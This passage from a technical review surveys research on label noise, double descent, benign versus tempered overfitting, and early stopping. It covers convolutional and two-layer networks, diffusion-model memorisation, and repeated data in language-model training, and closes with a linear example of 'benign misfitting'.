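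Early stopping seems to help more when labels are noisier in other network designs too. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) describes a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. The network's test error also fell twice, and stopping at the minimum was critical for good performance. The paper explains this double descent as the sum of two curves that each fall and then rise, reaching their lowest points at different times. A second descent can also occur in models with fewer parameters than training examples, so it is not by itself a sign of benign overfitting.

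Whether test error falls a second time also depends on the network's size. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) covers convolutional networks trained for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. Test error showed a second descent in networks wide enough to fit the training set, but did not come back down in narrower ones. In the wide networks, the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input also rose and then fell. These networks seem to have become smoother late in training while still fitting the labels they had memorised.

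*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) reports the longest training runs, using three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels changed to a wrong class.

| Hidden layers | Length of training | Test loss after the network began to fit wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100,000 epochs | Rose until about epoch 7,000, then fell |
| 4 | 1,000,000 epochs | Levelled off |
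| 2 | 1,000,000 epochs | Rose, with no second fall |

By the end of training, all three networks had fitted the correct and the wrong labels about equally well, so neither fitting the labels closely nor training for a very long time was enough to produce a second descent.

Kubo and colleagues also investigated how a network could fit wrong labels without disturbing its other predictions. They compared the average activity of the hidden neurons for correctly labelled and mislabelled images of the same class, such as frogs. The two patterns grew apart during training, mostly in the layers nearest the output. Test images that the network classified correctly produced patterns close to those of the correctly labelled training images. This resembles the split into a predicting part and a noise-fitting part in the theory of benign overfitting. However, the four-layer network separated the two groups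 about as well as the six-layer one but had no second descent, so the separation alone can't explain the second descent.

Kubo and colleagues call the final state of the largest network benign overfitting, but their evidence, which comes from a single training set, doesn't fully support that claim. Their measure, cross-entropy, can fall because a network becomes less confident in its wrong answers, even if it makes just as many.

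### Wider networks lose less

Wen and colleagues found a similar effect of network size in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*. They flipped between 10% and 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained residual networks for 200 epochs. At every noise level, validation accuracy rose and then fell sharply, and more noise made the fall steeper. They then fixed the noise at 20% and made the network up to four times wider. The best accuracy during training hardly changed, but the final accuracy improved with width, so wider networks lost less accuracy between their peak and the end of training.

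Wen and colleagues trained on ImageNet without added noise for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90. The validation loss rose as the network fitted more of the training set. They suspect that ImageNet's own labelling errors and its size are responsible. A residual network with about ten million parameters has roughly 10 parameters per ImageNet image, compared with about 200 per CIFAR-10 image.

Wen and colleagues support this with a theorem about linear classifiers on two noisy clusters of data. If the number of parameters per example stays fixed and some labels are wrong, the fully trained classifier keeps a positive excess error however large the training set, while a classifier stopped at the right time does not. The theorem's lower bound on the excess error shrinks quickly as the number of parameters per example rises, which fits the width experiment. But Wen and colleagues say it is unclear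 how the parameter count of a linear model relates to that of a neural network.

The ImageNet result is also weaker evidence of harm than the CIFAR-10 one because it, too, concerns the cross-entropy and not the number of mistakes. Wen and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on a collection of English text called Penn Treebank. Its validation loss showed strong overfitting, but the same limitation applies. Text is naturally noisy in the sense that the preceding words rarely determine the next one.

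### Random labels on pictures of cars

If the harm from late training shrinks as networks grow, it might disappear in a large enough network. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found something close to this. Their training set contained 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs from CIFAR-10 with correct labels, and 1,400 cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They tracked the error on 2,000 new cats and dogs and the memorisation error on the training cars.

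Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compared six designs. In one, a convolutional network kept its random starting features and trained only its output layer. The other five trained all their weights: convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, and two residual networks. Each design came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per image, or roughly 7,000, 70,000 and 700,000 in total. They trained the five fully trainable designs for 1,500 epochs on squared loss, with a constant learning rate and no penalty on large weights. They repeated each run about 30 times from different starting weights.

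The fixed-feature network and the smaller or shallower ones eventually showed the familiar rise in test error as they memorised the cars. The larger and deeper networks showed essentially no such rise. They reached their best test results after fitting every random label, and stopping earlier brought no visible benefit.

Several further experiments gave similar results.

| Random labels on | Loss | Length of training | Larger, deeper networks late in training |
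|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 20% of the training set | Squared | 1,500 epochs | Essentially no rise in test error |
| Cars, 20% | Cross-entropy, with randomly shifted and mirrored images | 1,000 to 2,000 epochs | Test error stayed on a plateau |
| Cars, up to 80% | Both | 200 to 400 epochs | Plateau close to the lowest error |
| Cats and dogs, 20% | Squared | 1,500 epochs | Lowest error after memorisation, but some designs got visibly worse later |
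| Cats and dogs, 20% | Cross-entropy, with randomly shifted and mirrored images | 900 to 2,000 epochs | Close to the lowest error |

The cross-entropy runs in the second and last rows used networks with about 2.7 million parameters and a common training recipe for image classifiers. For the third row, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used one residual network and varied the batch size and the number of training images, which ranged from 1,536 to 9,216. In separate tests they changed the learning rate and replaced the optimiser, and large deep networks still lost less from late training than shallow ones, so the result is unlikely to be due to one particular training recipe.

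However, the main experiment is a mild test of noise. The car labels are random, so any prediction for a new car is wrong half the time, and memorising the training cars cannot make that worse. Fitting the noise can do harm only if it also causes errors on cats and dogs. Nakkiran and Bansal had already found that a wide residual network largely confined the effect of noise to the class that contained it. The car experiment is consistent with this, and also shows that the noise affects other classes in shallow networks but mostly not in deep ones.

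The same limit applies to the runs with 80% random labels, because all the random labels were on cars and every cat and dog still had its correct label. These runs show that a network can memorise many unrelated images while keeping a skill it learned from a small minority of the training set, but not that it could tolerate wrong labels on most of the cats.

The experiments with random labels on cats and dogs are more demanding. About half of the 1,400 random labels are correct by chance, so about 10% of the training set is mislabelled. A network that reproduced this noise would misclassify roughly 10% of new cats and dogs for that reason alone. If a network's test error is much lower than this before it memorises the wrong labels, the error should then rise clearly. In some designs, the larger deep networks trained on squared loss did get worse, though less than the shallow ones. With cross-entropy,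 test error changed little.

### How far the results conflict

The experiments differ in at least three ways that affect the answer.

| Experiments | Noise | Training set | Standard for the final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallinar and colleagues | Wrong labels in every class | Growing | The optimum; on SVHN also an early-stopped network |
| Nakkiran and Bansal | Wrong labels in chosen classes | Mostly fixed | The optimum and the pattern of the noise |
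| Wen and colleagues | Wrong labels in every class | Fixed | The network's best epoch |
| Boncoraglio and Zdeborová | Random labels on cars, or on some cats and dogs | Mostly fixed, about 7,000 images | The network's best epoch |

Part of the conflict arises because the papers use different standards. If a network's test error falls throughout training but levels off above the optimum, Mallinar and colleagues would call its overfitting tempered, while Boncoraglio and Zdeborová would see no reason to stop early. In their experiments, late training never did much harm, but the final test error varied a good deal with the number of images and the share of random labels. Wen and colleagues use the best epoch to approximate the optimum, which works only if the network comes close to the optimum at some point.

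In the SVHN experiment, early stopping clearly beat training to the end in a large residual network, which is harder to reconcile with the 2026 results. The difficulty of the task may explain the difference. Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, so an early-stopped network makes few mistakes, and any noise it memorises later immediately increases its error. Cats and dogs are much harder to tell apart, especially with only 5,600 correctly labelled images. A network may still be learning useful features of cats and dogs while it memorises wrong labels, and the improvement from those features can hide the harm from the wrong labels. If so, early stopping should start to help as the training set grows. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová varied the size of the training set only with the noise on cars, where memorising it does no harm.

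Another possibility is that large networks learn features that let them memorize wrong labels without harming their predictions on new data. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that training to the end is optimal for certain fixed kernels, but they leave open whether and how networks learn something similar.

Their runs also do not show what exact interpolation does, because after 1,500 epochs the squared loss was still positive and slowly falling, even in networks that classified every car as labelled. Training continued at a constant learning rate after these networks had fitted the random labels, and their loss fell further without much harm to their predictions. The early-stopping explanation could still be defended by saying that the networks had in effect stopped early, but only if most of the damage comes from the last part of the fit.

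In the experiments where label noise harmed the networks, much of the harm came before the training loss was close to zero. Nakkiran and Bansal's networks had copied the noise by the time they reached zero classification error, and Lai and colleagues' AlexNet runs passed their best point even earlier. The clearest results close to zero squared loss come from Mallinar and colleagues' fully connected networks, whose overfitting was tempered. Their wide residual networks were trained for a fixed 60 epochs rather than to a set loss. Testing whether a large convolutional network overfits benignly would require training it to nearly zero squared loss on increasingly large training sets, with wrong labels on the same classes that the test measures.

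## Does early stopping explain generalisation where the kernel description fails?

Early stopping can explain good prediction without kernels. Some networks that learn their own features pick up useful structure early in training and begin overfitting much later, so they predict well for a long period in between. But if training stops during this period, the network has not fitted the noise, so its success is not benign overfitting. Large language models are a different case, because their developers typically train them on each piece of text too few times to come near an exact fit.

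### Learning first, overfitting later

Outside the kernel regime there is no simple closed form for a network's output during training. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, used methods from statistical physics to follow a two-layer network from its first step to interpolation. The network has m neurons and computes

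$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x).$$

The inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, and each label is a function of the input's position along one hidden direction, plus noise. Gradient flow on the squared loss trains both layers. The number of training examples n, the input dimension d and the number of hidden neurons m are all large, and n/(md) stays fixed. In the main examples this ratio is 0.3, so the network has about 3.3 first-layer weights per training example.

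If the output weights $a_i$ start at a fixed size, the factor 1/m keeps the network out of the kernel regime at any width. Training then has three phases.

| Training time | What the network learns | Training and test error | Average output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of order 1 | The hidden direction | Fall together | Of order 1 |
| Between 1 and m | Little that helps on new data | Test error roughly constant, with a small gap above training error | Growing, but well below $\sqrt{m}$ |
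| Of order m and beyond | The noise | Training error goes to zero, test error rises | Of order $\sqrt{m}$ |

The delay occurs because the output weights have to grow. An older theorem by Bartlett implies that a network of this kind can fit noise of standard deviation τ only if its average output weight is at least of order $\tau\sqrt{m}$. With 10,000 neurons, weights that start near 1 have to grow roughly a hundredfold, which takes time of order $m$ under gradient flow.

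In the last phase the network's neurons also turn away from the hidden direction they had learned, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning", and its test error ends at the level of a method with a fixed kernel. In one of their examples, the squared test error comes close to its lowest possible value, the noise variance of 0.09, in the first phase. Their formulas give an error between 0.26 and 0.30 after interpolation, compared with 1.16 for always predicting zero. The excess risk levels off at around 0.2 as the network and the training set grow together, so the overfitting is tempered.

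If the output weights instead start at order $\sqrt{m}$, the network is in the lazy regime. It learns only the linear part of the target before it fits the noise, and never comes close to the optimum.

Montanari and Urbani conclude that training to interpolation is generally suboptimal and that the best time to stop is the end of the first phase. The exact stopping time hardly matters, because the test error stays roughly constant until a time of order m. At a fixed ratio of data to weights, larger networks also start to overfit later. Experimenters could therefore easily have stopped early without intending to.

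These results are not fully rigorous, because the calculation replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same mean and covariance. The calculation agrees well with simulations of real two-layer networks. Montanari and Urbani also proved, for bounded activation functions, that the gap between test and training error stays small for times well below $m^{1/4}$. With $m = 10{,}000$ neurons, $m^{1/4}$ is only 10, so the proof covers a small part of the period in which they expect no serious overfitting.

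### Wrong labels in a network that learns features

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer convolutional classifier trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a constant share of the training labels flipped. Each input has a signal patch and a patch of random background, as in the model of Cao and colleagues.

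They prove that training has two stages. At the end of the first, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Its test error is then at most $\exp(-d/(Cn))$ for some constant C, which is tiny because the proof requires d to be larger than $n^2$. In the second stage, the training loss becomes arbitrarily small and the network fits a constant share of the wrong labels. The test error is then at least half the flip rate, or at least 5% if 10% of the labels in each class are wrong.

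The logistic loss helps explain the order of the two stages. It gives each example a weight of $1/(1+e^{yf})$ in the gradient, where y is the assigned label (+1 or −1) and f is the network's output. At first all the weights are similar, so the correctly labelled majority determines what the network learns. Suppose the network's output then reaches 3 in favour of the true class on every example. A correctly labelled example now has a weight of 0.05 and a mislabelled one a weight of 0.95. Even if one label in ten is wrong, the mislabelled examples together have more than twice the weight of the correctly labelled ones. The network then fits the wrong labels by memorising the backgrounds of those examples.

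The lower bound on the final test error depends on an unusual test set, where every input reuses a training background with fresh noise added. A background from a mislabelled example can therefore make the network give the wrong label it memorised. New backgrounds would be nearly orthogonal to the memorised ones, which is much the same condition that let Frei and colleagues prove benign overfitting. So the theorem shows that late training does harm when new inputs share incidental features with mislabelled ones. Photographs may well share features this way, but the theorem does not show that fitting wrong labels is harmful in general.

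Han and colleagues also trained a deep convolutional network to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the wrong labels first fell and then rose to 100%, as the theory predicts. Throughout training, its test accuracy was lower than that of a network trained on correct labels. This comparison provides little evidence about early stopping, since wrong labels can reduce accuracy at any stage of training.

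Boncoraglio and Zdeborová point out that both theories concern shallow networks. Neither theory accounts for the large convolutional networks they trained, which reached their best test error after fitting every random label.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To train one, engineers add noise to training images and have a network predict that noise. The function that minimises the training loss has an explicit formula, and a model that matched it would reproduce its training images unless the number of images grew exponentially with the number of pixels. Something must therefore prevent a complete fit for the model to generate new images.

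Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that limiting the length of training can be enough to prevent over-parameterised models from memorising their training data. They trained a convolutional network with 4 million parameters on sets of between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality. They counted an image as copied if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

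Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of training set size. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image. These two rules give the following times.

| Training images | Best quality from about | Copying from about |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 steps | 38,000 steps |
| 1,024 | 100,000 steps | 310,000 steps |
| 8,192 | 100,000 steps | 2.5 million steps |
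| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | 9.8 million steps |

With fewer than about 330 training images, the network starts copying them before the images it generates are good. With more, it generates good new images for a period that lengthens in proportion to the size of the dataset. In the run with 32,768 images, the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps.

Copying began later with larger training sets even when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often. Copying therefore does not depend only on how often the network has seen each image. The runs that used at most 512 images per step could not show this, because for the larger datasets 300 steps per image always amounts to about 150,000 passes through the data.

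Doubling the network's width roughly halved both the time it took to learn and the time it took to memorise, so the relative margin between them stayed about the same. A network of a given size also cannot memorise a training set above a certain number of images, even with unlimited training, so early stopping is needed only below that number.

To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting weights. Training such a network is a form of kernel regression. The network learns the overall distribution through the kernel's large eigenvalues, which do not depend on the number of images. It memorises particular images through a separate group of small eigenvalues, and the time this takes grows in proportion to n. This is the same spectral filter that protects kernel regression from label noise. The networks in the face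 experiments could change their features, so the theory does not prove that they worked in the same way, but their two times scale with n as the theory predicts.

Montanari and Urbani's result has a similar form. In their model, m is proportional to n/d, so overfitting also begins at a time proportional to the number of examples per input dimension.

Diffusion models are the clearest case of early stopping explaining why an over-parameterised network generalises. They work well only before they memorise their training data, so they are not a case of benign overfitting.

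### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. To fit its training text exactly, it would have to give a probability of 1 to every token that came next, and so memorise a lot of noise.

In a single pass through the data, the model's loss on each passage is computed before the model has trained on it, so that loss is a fair estimate of test loss. Montanari and Urbani note that, under weak assumptions, training and test error do not differ as long as no example is repeated. Single-pass training therefore involves no overfitting, including benign overfitting.

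Chai and Xiong (2026) write in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, "increasingly repeats data" because the supply of public text grows more slowly than the demand for it. They do not give the number of passes over the data for particular commercial models. For fine-tuning, the shorter stage that follows, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites two passes over more than two million examples for the model Olmo 3 and "multiple epochs" for Llama 3.

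Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on repeated text for up to about four epochs is nearly as useful as training on the same amount of fresh text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports runs of 100 epochs on 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. In these runs, repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for about the first five epochs, and larger datasets could be repeated more times before further repetition stopped helping.

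Repeating the training data more times eventually raises the test loss. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens. Test loss reached its minimum after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. By 32 epochs, the two largest models were worse than if they had been trained on the text only once. The three smallest, with up to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in test loss even after 64 epochs.

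They also compared repeated text with an equal amount of fresh text. Over a range of smaller models, the extra test loss from repetition was about

$$0.02\left(\frac{(R-1)N}{U}\right)^{1.07}$$

bits per byte of text, where R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of different tokens. For a model with 300 million parameters and 1.2 billion tokens, this gives 0.015 after 4 epochs and 0.08 after 16. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, the ratio N/U stays the same and larger models tolerate about as many epochs as smaller ones. On general web text with 2.5 tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs stayed close to four for models of very different sizes.

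The simplest earlier theory, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, is a formula in which each further epoch adds less to the effective amount of data, up to a ceiling. Under this formula, repetition can stop helping but cannot cause this damage. However, about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher test loss.

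Their models were much smaller than commercial ones and used neither dropout nor a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty reduces the harm from repeating training data, so larger models in practice may go through more epochs than theirs did before repetition harms performance.

"Benign overfitting" is therefore a poor description of language-model pretraining. With one epoch or a few, the model does not come close to fitting its training data exactly, and with many epochs, overfitting does harm well before the model reaches an exact fit. Early stopping is a better description, at least in the literal sense. It helps explain generalisation when developers limit the number of epochs to avoid a rise in test loss, but not in a single pass, where there is no such rise to avoid and more fresh text would generally lower the test loss further.

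### When good predictors must fit their training data badly

A single pass can also produce a model that predicts new data well but fits its training data very badly. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) calls this benign misfitting and demonstrates it in a simple linear model.

Each training input has one signal coordinate of size $\sqrt{\gamma}$ and a nuisance part with squared length d. The nuisance parts of different inputs are orthogonal. Every training label is 1, with no label noise. In new inputs, the signal coordinate has variance γ, each of the d nuisance coordinates has variance 1, and the correct label is the signal coordinate divided by $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

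Gradient methods that start from zero build their predictor out of the training inputs. Suppose that each of the n inputs has the same coefficient, s/n. The prediction on every training input is then

$$\left(\gamma + \frac{d}{n}\right)s,$$

and the expected squared error on new inputs is

$$(\gamma s - 1)^2 + \frac{d}{n}s^2.$$

The term d/n appears in the training prediction because each training input overlaps with its own nuisance part inside the predictor. A new input has a different nuisance part, which adds only a small random error.

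In Ranade and Sahai's example, the signal strength γ is 100, and there are 50,000 nuisance dimensions and 100 training examples, so d/n is 500. Recovering the signal exactly requires γs = 1, so s = 0.01. The predictor then has a test error of 0.05, but it predicts 6 instead of 1 on every training input, which gives a training error of 25. Fitting the training labels exactly requires s = 1/600. The predictor then recovers only a sixth of the signal, and its test error is 0.70. Always predicting zero would give a training error and a test error of 1.

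The next table compares exact interpolation with the best linear predictor that can be built from the training inputs.

| Training examples | Test error of the best predictor | Its training error | Test error of exact interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 2,450 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 22 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.010 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The best predictor becomes useful at around $d/\gamma^2 = 5$ examples, and interpolation at around $d/\gamma = 500$. Between these two thresholds, a small test error requires a large training error. With 100 examples, if a linear predictor built from the training inputs has a test error of at most 0.1, its training error is at least 9.6. Other linear predictors do no better on average if the direction of the signal is unknown, but Ranade and Sahai give a nonlinear method that avoids the problem.

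One pass of stochastic gradient descent finds such a predictor if the learning rate is large enough. With 100 examples and a learning rate of 0.0002, the formulas give a test error of 0.07 and a training error of 24 after one pass. Each step moves the prediction past the label of the example it uses, so the error on that example changes sign and becomes about nine times as large. This does not harm predictions on new data if the example is not used again. In a second pass over the same data, the overshoots compound and the test error increases.

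A single pass helps here for a different reason than early stopping does in kernel regression. Gradient flow from zero raises the prediction on every training input from 0 to 1, and the test error falls throughout, ending at 0.70 with 100 examples. Stopping early or adding a ridge penalty would make the predictions worse. Large steps reach the better predictors because they overshoot the exact fit.
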